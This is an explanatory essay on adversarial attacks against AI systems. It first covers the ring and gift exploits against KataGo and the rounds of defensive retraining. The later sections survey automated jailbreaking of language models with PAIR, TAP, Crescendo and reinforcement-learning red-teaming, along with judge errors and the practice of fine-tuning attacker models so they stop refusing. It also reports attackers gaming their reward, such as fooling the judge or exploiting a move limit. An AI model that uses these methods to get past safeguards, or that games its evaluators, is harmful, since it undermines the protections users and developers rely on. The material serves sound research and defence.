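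FAR AI's *Game analysis* follows one game in detail, with commentary by Pelrine. KataGo plays Black with 1,600 visits, and a slightly earlier version of the attacker plays White. White's first moves are poor, and by move 9 KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning is above 90%. Pelrine would expect a strong human to have a big advantage in that position too.

On move 20 White starts to build a small square of four stones in one quarter of the board. By any normal judgement the square is dead. Elsewhere White plays close to the edges and leaves the centre to Black. Pelrine suspects that this makes KataGo so strong in the centre that it later ignores White's moves there.

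On move 74, White begins using its dead stones to help encircle Black's stones in the top left, which have formed a ring. The encirclement takes more than 100 moves. Black can still save the stones, and would then win by a huge margin. Pelrine thinks that someone who had played Go for only a few months might find the right move. KataGo plays elsewhere, and White's move 189 makes escape impossible. White wins by 83.5 points after another 109 moves.

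For most of a typical game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. In a different game, at 4,096 visits, the estimate swung from 91% at move 248 to below 1% at move 250 and above 99% at move 254. It fell below 1% again at move 266, returned to 99% at move 268 and was back below 1% at move 272. The attacker captured the ring on the next move.

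### Why more search didn't fix it

Searching more does help KataGo. The researchers took ten positions from games that it had lost at 1,600 visits, each the last point at which it could still have won. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of them.

But those games came from the earlier attacker, which had trained only against KataGo with up to 256 visits. The final attacker set its traps further in advance. KataGo's last chance came an average of 6.4 moves before the capture in 25 of the earlier attacker's wins, and 8.4 moves before it in 25 of the final attacker's wins against KataGo with 10 million visits. When the researchers gave KataGo a billion visits in each of five positions from games it had lost at 1 million visits, it chose a losing move every time.

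The attacker's own search sometimes contributed to its losses. Pelrine examined ten games that the attacker lost and found that in four of them it could have captured the ring but didn't. One reason was that its search modeled KataGo as a player without search, so it could predict that KataGo would not defend and put off a capture that was about to become impossible.

### Why does KataGo misjudge rings?

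David Wu offered an explanation in a comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a 2023 LessWrong post about the attack. KataGo uses a convolutional network, in which each layer combines information only from neighbouring points. To count the liberties of a large group, the network has to pass partial counts from stone to stone over many layers. A simple way to do this is for each point to add its own liberties to the count arriving from one side and pass the total to the other.

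That works for a line of stones, or for a group that branches like a tree. In a ring, the count can go all the way round, so the network adds the same liberties again. It might count eight or twelve liberties for a ring that has four, and KataGo would then not defend the ring. Wu thought that large rings that were not already safe for other reasons appeared in fewer than 0.1% of ordinary games, too few for the network to learn a more complicated method. He was more than 70% confident that this explanation was roughly right.

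The post's writer doubted that this fully explained the failure, because KataGo can solve simpler problems in which one group surrounds another. Wu replied that KataGo solves these problems when there is no large ring and fails when there is one. When he edited a position to break the ring but kept the inner group surrounded, the error usually went away.

Wang and colleagues found the same thing in a position from a real game. Changing the colour of one stone broke the ring. This change altered the score by at most one point and did not affect which groups were alive, but many KataGo networks evaluated the two boards completely differently. Inside the network, the difference was clearest in a few channels of layer 26, out of about 40 layers.

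These tests are good evidence that the ring causes the error, but they don't establish that the network's convolutional design explains it. FAR AI's *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that a later program built on a vision transformer, which is not a convolutional network, was also vulnerable, and that retraining KataGo helped but didn't solve the problem. Wu's point that rings rarely occur in training may therefore matter more than his point about the network's design.

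### Was the attacker just better at Go?

The pass attacker's losses to amateurs suggest that it is weak at Go. Tony Wang, the novice who beat the cyclic attacker, also won both of his games against the pass attacker by more than 250 points, according to FAR AI's *Human games*.

The cyclic attacker also wins only on boards with room for a ring. It trained on boards from 7 by 7 upwards, but it beat KataGo only on boards of 12 by 12 or larger, the same sizes on which it builds rings. A player with better general skill should have won some games on small boards too. The attacker has very little skill beyond this trick. FAR AI's *Cyclic attack* includes two games that it lost to KataGo at 10 million visits, by 127.5 and 282.5 points.

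The finished attacker did well against KataGo's strongest network and one from mid-training, but not against a much weaker one from very early in training. Pelrine studied how the early network survived a forerunner of the ring strategy and concluded that it probably didn't detect the danger. Like many human beginners, it made a lot of unnecessary defensive moves, and some of them happened to save its stones. The stronger networks had learned not to waste moves on groups that seemed safe.

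### Other engines and a human attacker

Wang and colleagues also ran the cyclic attacker, without further training, against two other superhuman programs. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo. Its search still predicted the moves KataGo would make, so it repeatedly mispredicted its actual opponents' moves.

Those are low win rates, but a beginner should have no chance against either program. In a reply to readers, Wang pointed out that someone who won 3.5% of games against the top-ranked player would be among the 250 best players in the world. He also said the attacker won these games by capturing rings. David Wu tested Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and a third program, MiniGo, on positions with rings, and all three misjudged them badly.

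People applied the strategy to other programs much more successfully than the attacker did. Pelrine studied the attacker's games and then played without computer help. As Wang and colleagues describe his method, he sets up a small group, lets the program surround it, then surrounds the program's encircling stones and secures the capture before the program reacts. Meanwhile, he has to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game.

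On the online server KGS, he won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a customised KataGo and the strongest bot available there at the time. In the remaining game he captured the ring but still lost on points. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would make a top professional almost certain to beat anyone. He beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits each, and won six of nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits. Other players have since used the strategy against ELF OpenGo, FineArt, Leela Zero and Sai.

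Pelrine is a 6-dan amateur, a rank that *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* compares to international master in chess. He could beat these programs, though top professionals normally can't.

How much credit Pelrine deserves is debatable. One commenter on the LessWrong post objected that the strategy came from a large training run and a human merely carried it out. The post's writer compared this to chess players who use a computer to prepare for an opponent and still get the credit when they win. The objection matters to anyone hoping to find faults in a superhuman system, because Pelrine needed only game records to use KataGo's blind spot, but finding it took more than a thousand processor-days of training against KataGo's own network. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had previously exploited it in more than three years of public use.

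## Could KataGo be trained out of the weakness?

David Wu began training KataGo against the ring attack in December 2022. He created positions in which the attack was already under way and started 0.08% of the self-play games from them. FAR AI reports in *Early adversarial training* that, even without search, a network from May 2023 beat the original attacker in 94.1% of 2,000 games.

Wang and colleagues then resumed training the attacker against that network. The attacker won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits and 17.5% of 40 games at 100,000. It still captured rings, but now built them in the middle of one side instead of in a corner.

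Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), some of whom had helped find the ring attack, tested Wu's defence on later networks in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* and added two defences of their own. They thought attacks should be easy to defend against in Go because KataGo is far better than any human, an attacker can only make legal moves, and an amateur who knows about rings can deal with them.

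They wanted a program that takes a lot of computation to beat and never loses through a blunder that a person would avoid. By their definition, a program fails the second requirement if an all-knowing observer could pick a moment in a game, hand the decision to a person of ordinary skill, and reliably get a much better result. Against a ring attack, the person would capture the attacker's stones inside the ring before the attacker could capture the ring. None of the programs they tested met this standard.

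### Starting games from ring positions

By December 2023, KataGo had been training on ring positions for a year. The share of self-play games using these positions had grown to a few tenths of a percent as online players found more configurations that it misjudged. Tseng and colleagues estimate that the network from that month was already superhuman at 64 visits. They trained two attackers against it.

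One attacker started training from an early version of the original attacker, saved before it had learned to use rings, so that it might learn a different attack. It did, and won 91% of games at 512 visits.

This "gift attack" depends on superko, a rule against recreating an earlier board position, which prevents endless loops. KataGo has a single stone trapped next to one of the attacker's dead groups. It needlessly adds a second stone, the gift, and the attacker captures both. KataGo would normally capture one stone back, but that would restore the position before the gift, so superko forbids it. The attacker uses its next move to make the group safe.

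FAR AI goes through one such game in *Positional adversarial training*. KataGo estimates its chance of winning at 98% by move 24. It first offers two stones at move 206, and its gifts are harmless until the attacker strengthens its position at move 263. A gift at move 344 then brings a dead group back to life, and another at move 366 decides the game.

Wu looked at the network's raw outputs and described the results in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a post about the research. KataGo receives the superko rule as an input, but its predictions for these positions didn't change when he changed the rule. The same shape turns up fairly often in ordinary games, where the stones are played in a different order and the gift does no harm. His best guess was that the network had overgeneralised from those games.

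The trap plays out within two or three moves, so more search usually exposes it, and the attack's success rate drops sharply above 1,024 visits. Pelrine carried out the gift attack by hand when KataGo used a single visit, but failed in several attempts at 256 and 512 visits.

The attacker also learned to exploit a weakness in its own training program by dragging games out to the 900-move limit, where the program scored the board as it stood. At one point, 59% of the attacker's games ended this way. The researchers stopped this by counting such games as worse than the heaviest normal defeat.

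Their other attacker was trained further from the one that had beaten the May 2023 network. It won 65% of games against the December network at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536, again by capturing rings. It built almost the same shape inside the ring every time, which Tseng and colleagues take as a sign that Wu's training had left it fewer ways to attack.

In February 2024, Wu added positions from both attackers to KataGo's training. By May, the gift attacker had lost all 200 test games at 512 visits, and the ring attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits had dropped from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then trained another ring attacker, which built larger, oblong rings. It beat the May network in 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536, and it was still improving when they stopped training it.

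The weaknesses left after a repair are not always more obscure than the ones before it. KataGo's weakness to large rings had apparently been there all along, and the earlier attacker had learned to exploit a harder one. The attacker that used large rings also won 35% of games at 65,536 visits against the older December network, more than the attacker trained specifically for that network. Pelrine found large rings easier too. Against the December network, he needed over 20 attempts to copy the earlier attacker's method at 512 visits, but succeeded with large rings on his third attempt at 4,096 visits.

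### Nine rounds of attack and repair

Hand-written positions cover only attacks that somebody has already seen. Tseng and colleagues therefore automated the process, starting from the original ring attacker and the KataGo network it had beaten. In each round they retrained the defender, which played 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest attacker and the rest against itself. Then they froze the defender and trained the attacker to beat it.

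The self-play games were meant to preserve KataGo's general skill, and they mostly did. After nine rounds, the defender was about 107 Elo points weaker than the original network and lost 66% of their games at 4,096 visits each, but it was still clearly superhuman. Retraining had weakened the simulated runner in You Shall Not Pass much more.

The researchers then played every attacker against every defender. When the defender searches at least 16 positions per move, the usual winners look like this for three successive rounds:

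| | Round 1 attacker | Round 2 attacker | Round 3 attacker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Round 1 defender | Attacker | Attacker | Attacker |
| Round 2 defender | Defender | Attacker | Attacker |
| Round 3 defender | Defender | Defender | Attacker |

Whichever side trained last tended to win. Retrained defenders usually beat the latest attacker more than 95% of the time at 256 visits, and they kept beating the older ones. Their training data was large enough to hold games from all the earlier rounds, so they continued to train on the older attacks.

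The attackers' success against old defenders needs a different explanation, because their training data from each round was gone by the end of the next. An attack that works on a newer defender apparently works on the older ones too. If each repair had brought back an old weakness, the table would show cycles, with early attackers beating late defenders. It doesn't, so the defenders made progress.

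The attackers from rounds 5, 6 and 8 were exceptions, doing badly against their own defenders at 16 visits or more. Tseng and colleagues think it more likely that these attackers got stuck in training than that the defenders were secure, because the round 9 attacker beat all three defenders, even at 4,096 visits.

The round 9 attacker won 59% of games against the final defender at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. It too captured rings, usually with a small diamond of its own stones in the middle. The nine attackers' rings differ only slightly to a human player, and someone who knows how to stop one could almost certainly stop them all.

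A real attacker wouldn't have eight earlier defenders to practise on, so the researchers trained two more attackers against the final defender alone. One began from the same early version as the gift attacker, a version that had not yet learned about rings, and still developed a ring attack. It left many of its own stones open to immediate capture. Instead of capturing them, KataGo made a connecting move that doomed its own ring. This attacker won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096.

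The other attacker's training started from the finished ring attacker. It won 91% of its games at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096. It passed on its first few moves, and FAR AI's *Iterated adversarial training* offers only guesses about why this helped.

These attackers used 600 visits per move, slightly more than their target when it used 512, but they didn't win because of the extra search. With no search at all, they and the gift attacker still won between 13% and 29% of their games.

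It is hard to tell whether longer training would have made the two attackers succeed at 4,096 visits. Both had stopped improving, but the original ring attacker had also stalled before it learned to beat KataGo at high visits. The round 9 attacker never trained against more than 512 visits and still won at 65,536.

### Why didn't the repairs carry over?

In his comment on *Beyond the Board*, Wu argued that "the ring attack" is an enormous family of positions. The ring can be large or small, solid or loosely connected, and may or may not enclose a safe point of its own. The group inside can be alive, dead or undecided. The number of liberties each group has can vary, and the ring may be in a capturing race with another group outside it.

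Ordinary races between groups are just as varied as positions with rings, but self-play produces huge numbers of these races and few rings. What KataGo learns from ordinary races doesn't carry over to rings well enough. Wu expected many separate errors to remain, some in positions that people would call simple. An attacker finds one or two of these errors more or less by chance and then has no reason to look for others.

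Other matches support this. The defenders from the nine rounds had never played the ring attacker trained against KataGo's December 2023 network. They got steadily better at beating it up to round 4 and then stopped improving, so practice against some rings gave limited help against others. The round 9 attacker had never trained against the December network, yet it beat that network in 66% of games at 256 visits and 36% at 4,096, so Wu's training had not covered whatever the attacker was exploiting.

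### Replacing the network

Wu had suggested that the weakness came from KataGo's convolutional network. Tseng and colleagues tested this by training a Go program with a vision transformer instead. A vision transformer splits the board into small patches, and each layer can combine information from any of them, however far apart.

FAR AI's researchers trained a Go-playing vision transformer from scratch through self-play. They estimate that it was just short of superhuman at 32,768 visits and superhuman at 65,536. It reached ninth place on the KGS server and won two of three games against professionals. *Vision transformer* attributes the loss to a complicated opening that early versions of KataGo had also misplayed. KataGo's developers had fixed that opening by adding positions from it to the training games, much as Wu later did with rings. The method seems to work well on a single known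 sequence of moves.

The original ring attacker, with no further training, won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits. After further training, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. Pelrine also beat the transformer at 65,536 visits with a ring, and found this the easiest of the attacks to carry out.

The researchers also built a ring position on an 11 by 11 board, where a network has much less distance to cover. Black is winning, but the transformer at 512 visits gave White, on average, a 79.9% chance of winning. When they swapped one stone to break the ring, the transformer's estimate for White fell to 1.7%, correctly favoring Black.

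So the weakness can occur without convolution. A much deeper transformer might still avoid it, and the researchers mention that a hybrid of convolution and a transformer did better on ring positions but remained vulnerable. They now suspect self-play. If a program plays only copies of itself, its games may never reveal that its method of judging groups fails on rings.

They also found that as the transformer became stronger at ordinary Go during training, it lost more often to the original ring attacker. The same was true of a convolutional network they trained for comparison. The transformer became vulnerable at a somewhat higher level of play than the convolutional network did, which may mean that it is slightly more robust.

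### What did the attacks cost?

Tseng and colleagues also measure training in V100 processor-days. An attacker's total includes the training of any earlier attacker that it continued from.

| Attacker | Target | New training | Total training | Total as share of target's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original ring attacker | KataGo, June 2022 | 2,223 | 2,223 | 10% |
| Gift attacker | KataGo, December 2023 | 1,697 | 1,861 | 6% |
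| Ring attacker | KataGo, December 2023 | 1,098 | 4,476 | 13% |
| Large-ring attacker | KataGo, May 2024 | 293 | 3,671 | 9% |
| Round 9 attacker | Defender after nine rounds | 1,005 | 7,337 | 26% |
| Separate attacker, from the early version | Defender after nine rounds | 1,237 | 1,401 | 5% |
| Ring attacker | Transformer | 409 | 2,632 | 467% |

Wang and colleagues had estimated that training the original attacker took 14% as much compute as training KataGo. The figure here is 10% because the later work gives a higher estimate for KataGo's training. The transformer's 467% is weak evidence of a strong defence, because the researchers had trained it only briefly, for 563 processor-days. Adapting an existing attacker to it took less than that.

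The round 9 attacker used 26% as much compute as the defender, but this figure depends on how one counts the training of earlier attackers. The defender's total is 28,296 processor-days, of which the original KataGo network accounts for 21,681 and all nine rounds of retraining for only 282. The remaining 6,330 or so went into the original attacker and the attackers from the first eight rounds. They count towards the defender's total because it needed those attackers to train against, and they also count towards the attacker's total of 7,337. Leaving them out of the defender's total raises the figure to 33%, while counting only the attacker's new training in round 9 against the defender's full total lowers it to below 4%.

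Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 5,114 processor-days, 18 times as much as retraining the defenders. That ratio compares the computation used to find weaknesses with the computation used to fix them. The 26% figure compares an attacker's training with all of its target's training, most of which taught the target to play Go.

Closing a hole takes much less computation than finding one. In round 4, closing one took 8 processor-days, while the search for the next took 1,195, about 420 of them probably unnecessary because of a poor training schedule. This difference doesn't necessarily favour the developer, who has to find a hole before closing it, while an outsider only has to find one that the developer missed.

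### Did the defences help?

The defenses helped against the attacks they were trained on, and they made some new attacks require more computation. The round 1 attacker needed 238 processor-days to work up to a defender using 1,024 visits. The attackers in rounds 5 to 8 used between 304 and 862 processor-days each and got no further than 16 to 64 visits, though the researchers cut some of those runs short. *Beyond the Board* likewise reports that new attacks took more computation than attacking an undefended KataGo.

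Attackers need the extra compute mostly against targets that search a lot. After 500 processor-days of training, the separate attacker that started from the early version was winning over 60% of games against the final defender at 256 visits. The original ring attacker needed more processor-days than that to learn to exploit an undefended KataGo. At 256 visits, KataGo is still superhuman in ordinary games.

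More search on its own was a weak remedy. Tseng and colleagues compared the extra search each defended program needed against its attackers with the extra search it needed to beat a copy of itself with a fixed search budget. Beating the strongest attackers took more search than beating the copy, although these attackers follow what the researchers call a weak, degenerate strategy. The gift attacker and the separate attackers from the nine-round experiment were much easier to stop with more search.

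A developer can therefore defend KataGo with little compute against someone who uses a published attack unchanged. But all three defences failed against attackers who could run the new network and used a few hundred to a thousand processor-days to adapt the attack. Attackers of this kind are the better test, since anyone can download KataGo.

### What might work better

Old attacks are easy to defend against, so Tseng and colleagues think a developer might be able to secure a Go program by training it on a large enough collection of them. They had attacks from nine rounds, nearly all variations on the ring. The main obstacle is producing more, and they suggest methods that don't need a complete attacker for each one. Latent adversarial training, for example, disturbs the numbers inside the network directly, without searching for a game that would produce the disturbance.

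Another suggestion is to train against a varied population of opponents, as AlphaStar did with its exploiters. One such method, policy-space response oracles, repeatedly adds a new player trained to beat a mixture of the existing ones. DeepNash is designed to learn an approximate Nash equilibrium directly, and it has worked in Stratego, a board game with a far larger game tree than Go. With these methods, KataGo might encounter rings in training without anyone adding them deliberately. The methods could also require a lot of computation, as Czempin and Gleave found in Laser Tag.

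The last proposal is to keep updating the target while an attacker is still learning to exploit it. This could help a company that runs its program on its own servers and can watch the games. It would do little for a program like KataGo, because an attacker can download a copy and practise against it in private.

### KataGo today

The May 2024 network is the latest that Tseng and colleagues attacked. KataGo released a larger 28-block network that same month, but to test it they would have had to adapt their attack software. According to KataGo's training site, the project released its first version with transformer support in July 2026 and began moving its self-play to transformers at the end of August. Its strongest rated network is now a transformer.

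No adversarial test of either the 28-block networks or the new transformers seems to have been published. The site's ratings don't measure resistance to adversarial attacks, because they come only from ordinary games between KataGo networks. The older transformer's failure doesn't establish that the new ones are vulnerable, because it had much less training than KataGo's current networks and wasn't trained on Wu's ring positions, as the new ones presumably were.

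KataGo's developers don't seem to regard the problem as solved. According to *Extra Networks*, KataGo's page of specially trained versions, work on particular blind spots was continuing through 2025. The page also describes Go networks in general as comparatively weak when very large groups are at stake or when two groups race to capture each other, and a ring attack usually involves both.

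## How does one language model search another for failures?

The attacker that learned to capture KataGo's rings of stones played about a million games. A language model attacking another language model often needs only a few dozen attempts and no special training, because it has been trained on human writing and can already phrase a request in many ways. Failed attempts are useful too, because the wording of a refusal can show which part of a request caused it.

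The search is a loop between three models. The attacker writes an input, the target replies, and the judge decides whether the reply counts as a failure. The attacker then receives the judge's verdict, and usually the reply as well, and writes another input.

### Generating questions in bulk

Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) built an early version of this loop at DeepMind, described in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*. The target was a chatbot made by giving Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, written instructions on how to behave. It lacked the safety training of later chatbots. The attacker was also Gopher, with different instructions, so neither side was weaker. The judge was a much smaller version of Gopher trained to recognise offensive replies.

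They tried four ways of producing questions. The simplest was to have the attacker continue a list of questions to ask someone, with no feedback. The second was to show it five earlier questions as examples, favouring ones that had worked. The third was to train it on the successful questions. The fourth was reinforcement learning, with a reward based on the judge's score and a penalty for writing too differently from how the attacker wrote before.

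| Method | Offensive replies | Unique three-word phrases in the questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Continuing a list | 3.7% | 70.5% |
| Five earlier questions as examples | 7.7% | 66.8% |
| Training on successful questions | 8.7% | 61.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, strong penalty | 13.9% | 60.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, weak penalty | 42.3% | 23.3% |

As the attacker's success rate rose, its questions became less varied. With the weakest penalty, 78% of them contained the word "invisible", because the attacker had learned that asking the chatbot what it would do if it were invisible often drew an offensive answer. A developer who fixed the chatbot's answer to that one question would have dealt with most of the failures this attacker found. For comparison, questions that paid human testers wrote drew offensive replies 11.7% of the time.

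The less successful methods were still useful because they were easy to run at scale. The simplest method's half a million questions produced 18,444 replies that the judge flagged as offensive and 1,709 that repeated at least 13 consecutive words of training data. When Perez and colleagues had the attacker ask for phone numbers, 3,206 of 100,000 replies contained one. Some were real, including a hospital's number that the chatbot gave as its own. The attacker also found problems that people had missed. Of the 100 phrases most closely linked to offensive replies, 37 did not appear in the human testers' dataset.

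### Refining a single request

In most of those experiments, the attacker never saw the target's replies. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced PAIR, a method that shows the attacker every reply. The attacker receives a harmful request that the target should refuse and writes a prompt meant to get an answer anyway. A judge scores the reply. If the attempt failed, PAIR adds the prompt, reply and score to the attacker's conversation history, and the attacker writes a short assessment of what went wrong, followed by a new prompt. The target sees each prompt as the start of a new conversation, so it can't detect repeated attempts at the same request.

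PAIR runs many of these searches in parallel. In the main experiments, it ran 30 searches per request with up to three attempts each, or at most 90 attempts in total.

*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra et al., 2023) turned this into a tree search called TAP. At each step, the attacker writes four variations of every prompt it is still working on. An evaluator model discards any that have drifted from the original request, and the rest go to the target. The evaluator scores the replies from 1 to 10, and TAP keeps the ten highest-scoring prompts for the next step. The search stops at the first reply that scores 10, or after ten steps. A search can therefore make up to 400 attempts, though it usually took far fewer.

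Against GPT-4 Turbo, TAP succeeded on 84% of requests with an average of 22.5 attempts. Without branching, it succeeded on only 48%. Without the check for off-topic prompts, it succeeded on 72% but needed an average of 55.4 attempts. The check matters because an attacker's prompt was much more likely to be off-topic if the previous one had been.

### Spreading the attack over a conversation

PAIR and TAP try to get the whole harmful response with one message. *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) describes Crescendo, an attack that uses several. It opens with a harmless question on a related topic, and each later message asks for slightly more, building on what the target has just written. Unlike in PAIR and TAP, the target sees the earlier messages and its own replies. The attack depends on this because language models tend to continue patterns in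 recent text, especially their own. No single message looks very harmful, which makes the attack harder to filter.

If the target refuses, the attacker goes back a step and rewords the message, so the refusal disappears from the conversation. Russinovich and colleagues first did this by hand. They tested seven chat systems and models on ten forbidden tasks, with up to four attempts at each, and the target complied in 69 of the 70 combinations.

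They then automated the attack, with one model writing the messages and another judging the replies. Studies set different limits on the attack. For example, in *PsychoPass*, a 2026 study of such conversations, the judge scores each reply from 0 to 1, and the attack succeeds if a score passes 0.8 within eight turns. The attacker may backtrack at most twice.

### Rewarding variety

None of these methods trains the attacker. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI returned to reinforcement learning in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, and tried to stop the attacker from repeating itself. They first had a language model write thousands of different goals, each with its own yes-or-no test for the judge. The separate tests made it possible to train the attacker on prompt injections, for which no general test exists because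 the same reply, such as one in French, may be a sign of a successful injection or exactly what the user wanted.

The attacker then makes a series of attempts at each goal and earns more for attempts that differ from its earlier ones. The researchers represent each attack as a list of numbers and remove the part that reflects its subject, so that changing the topic doesn't count as changing tactics. They multiply the rewards for success and novelty instead of adding them, so the attacker can't do well by neglecting either. Suppose one attack scores 0.95 for success and 0.1 for novelty, and another scores 0.5 for both. Adding would favour the first, by 1.05 to 1, but multiplying favours the second, by 0.25 to 0.095. The full reward also penalises length, because the attacker found that padding its attacks with arbitrary text made them look more varied.

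Ordinary reinforcement learning produced jailbreaks that succeeded 96% of the time but were nearly identical, scoring 0.05 for variety of tactics. The full method succeeded 79% of the time and scored 0.48. On prompt injections it succeeded 35% of the time, compared with 2% for the same attacker before training. The results varied a lot between training runs. Beutel and colleagues also warn that nobody has a good measure of variety. A rival method scored fairly well on their measure, but its attacks looked much the same to a human reader.

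### How much does the feedback help?

Chao and colleagues found that PAIR usually succeeded on the first or second attempt after a fresh start, and that further refinement helped less and less. Beyond 50 attempts in a row, the attacker got stuck repeating itself. This suggests that PAIR succeeded largely by trying many different openings. It also relied partly on human-written examples of attacks. When the researchers removed these from the attacker's instructions, PAIR's success rate against Vicuna-13B, a small open chat model, fell from 93% to 76%. Removing the written assessments lowered it only to 87%.

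More recent attackers seem to make better use of feedback. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, gave a model a tool for testing attacks on a target from OpenAI's GPT-5 series. The tool can return everything the target did, the judge's comments and the probabilities the target assigned to its words. An attacker that refined its attack after each attempt succeeded more often than one that made the same number of independent attempts, and its advantage grew with the number of attempts.

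An attacker also does better when it gets feedback from the model it is trying to break. Mehrotra and colleagues took 49 prompts that had worked against Vicuna-13B and tried them on other models. Only 7 worked on GPT-4 and 4 on Claude 3 Opus, although TAP broke both models far more often when it attacked them directly. This is partly because Vicuna was easy to break, so the search against it stopped before finding stronger prompts.

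### Early cases of a weaker attacker

Several of these experiments used a weaker model to attack a stronger one, although few were designed to study that mismatch. Newer models have long since replaced all the models in this table.

| Attacker | Target | Method | Attempts | Success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gopher, 7 billion parameters | Gopher chatbot, 280 billion | Earlier questions as examples | One per question | Up to 13.4% of questions |
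| Vicuna-13B | GPT-4 | PAIR | 16.6 on average when successful | 62% of 50 requests |
| Mixtral | GPT-4 | PAIR | Up to 90 | 48% of 100 requests |
| Vicuna-13B | GPT-4 | TAP | 28.8 on average | 90% of 50 requests |
| Vicuna-13B | GPT-4o | TAP | 16.2 on average | 94% of 50 requests |
| Vicuna-13B | Claude 3 Opus | TAP | 116.2 on average | 60% of 50 requests |
| A model the size of GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 Turbo | Reinforcement learning for variety | Ten per request | 79% of attempts |

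The small Gopher model did about as well as the large one. With the simplest method, 4.3% of its questions drew offensive replies, compared with 3.7% for the large model, and its questions were more varied. Relying heavily on the most successful earlier questions produced a rate of 13.4%, and over a third of the resulting questions were themselves offensive.

In the TAP experiments, Vicuna wrote the prompts, but GPT-4 filtered them and scored the replies, even when GPT-4 was also the target. Vicuna therefore did not break GPT-4 alone. It may not have needed this help, though. Panfilov and colleagues had each attacker act as its own judge during the search, and found that the choice of judge did not affect the success rate once the attacker had enough attempts.

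The target's general skill did not explain which models resisted these attacks. Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters was far less capable than GPT-4, yet TAP broke it on only 4% of requests. PAIR, using Vicuna, succeeded on 10% of requests against Llama 2 and 6% against each of two early Claude models. Chao and colleagues attribute these low rates to the models' extensive safety training. But Llama 2 was not secure, because an attack that used its weights and vastly more queries succeeded on 54% of the same requests.

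The newer GPT-4o was slightly easier to break than GPT-4, but later targets have resisted this kind of attacker better. When Panfilov and colleagues ran PAIR, TAP and Crescendo against more recent models, their success rate dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. Stronger attackers still succeed. One trained by Wallace and colleagues found working prompt injections for every GPT-5 model up to GPT-5.5, though GPT-5.6 is more robust.

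### When the judge is wrong

All of these success rates depend on a judge. Chao and colleagues tested six judges on 100 prompts and replies that three experts had labelled, about half of them real jailbreaks. Four of the judges show the range:

| Judge | Harmless replies flagged | Jailbreaks missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 16% | 7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 7% | 51% |
| Llama Guard, a safety classifier | 7% | 47% |
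| A search for typical refusal phrases | 23% | 16% |

They chose Llama Guard for their main experiments because they thought counting a harmless reply as a jailbreak was worse than missing a real one. This choice probably makes some of their success rates too low.

False alarms are a bigger problem in a search than in a single test, because the search stops as soon as the judge flags a success. If a judge had an independent 7% chance of flagging each harmless reply, it would flag at least one in ten replies 52% of the time, and at least one in 90 almost always. Real judges are more likely to make mistakes on some replies than on others. Llama Guard flagged none of the replies in PAIR's roughly 9,000 attempts against Claude 2, presumably because plain refusals are easy to recognise. The risk is in borderline replies, such as those that sound cooperative but contain nothing useful, and an attacker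 that keeps revising its prompts is likely to elicit some.

An attacker trained on the judge's scores can learn to fool the judge instead of the target. The 79% that Beutel and colleagues report for jailbreaks is the share of replies that OpenAI's content filter flagged. When they checked whether the replies did what the attacker had been told to achieve, about 3% of them did. The attacker had mostly learned to get the target to write things the filter would flag, which may still be a failure worth knowing about, though not the one it was told to find.

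Other mistakes come from the judge's training. The classifier that Perez and colleagues used had learned from conversations in which a hostile human always spoke first, so it judged opening messages too harshly. Adding "Hello" to the start of each conversation cut by a factor of 3.5 the share of the attacker's questions that it labeled offensive. Russinovich and colleagues had the opposite problem when they used GPT-4 as the judge. Its responses sometimes acknowledged that the target had completed the forbidden task but did not label the attack a success, on the grounds that doing so would break its safety rules. The researchers added a second judge to review the first one's reasoning.

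Human checks can show whether such errors change the conclusion. Mehrotra and colleagues found that their GPT-4 judge wrongly flagged 13% of harmless replies but missed no jailbreaks. When they labelled replies themselves, mostly without knowing which method had produced them, TAP still beat PAIR by 18 percentage points against GPT-4 Turbo. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) offers weaker support for its figures. Its automated judge scored 54.2% of Crescendo attacks as successful against a model whose defence had limited earlier single-message attacks to an average success rate of 3.8%. The researchers noticed that the judge did not always follow their definition of success, but they confirmed only five attacks by hand.

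### When the attacker refuses

Safety training also makes models reluctant to attack other models. When Chao and colleagues compared three attackers against Vicuna-13B, GPT-3.5 succeeded on 69% of requests, Vicuna itself on 78%, and Mixtral on 88%. They suspect that GPT-3.5 did worst because of its safety training and its trouble following the required format. Such a comparison can understate a model's ability to attack if the model is reluctant to try.

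The early attackers were so weak largely because researchers needed models that wouldn't refuse the task. They picked models such as Vicuna and Mixtral, which had little safety training, and Beutel and colleagues started from a model with none. Panfilov and colleagues used fine-tuning to stop refusals, with only about 1,500 harmful examples. This left general abilities mostly intact, so they could compare the skill of 22 open models without refusals affecting the results.

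## What happens to attack success as the target outgrows the attacker?

With refusals removed, Panfilov and colleagues could measure how success depends on the skill of both models. They tested their attackers against 29 targets, in more than 600 pairings. Each attacker used four methods that imitate human testers, including PAIR, TAP and Crescendo, to try to get answers to 50 harmful requests, with up to 25 attempts at each. Stronger models made better attackers, and success fell quickly once the target's exam score passed the attacker's.

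The paper's first version, *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (2025), covered more than 500 pairings. The revision replaced "laws" in the title with "trends", which is more accurate because some targets deviate widely from the pattern.

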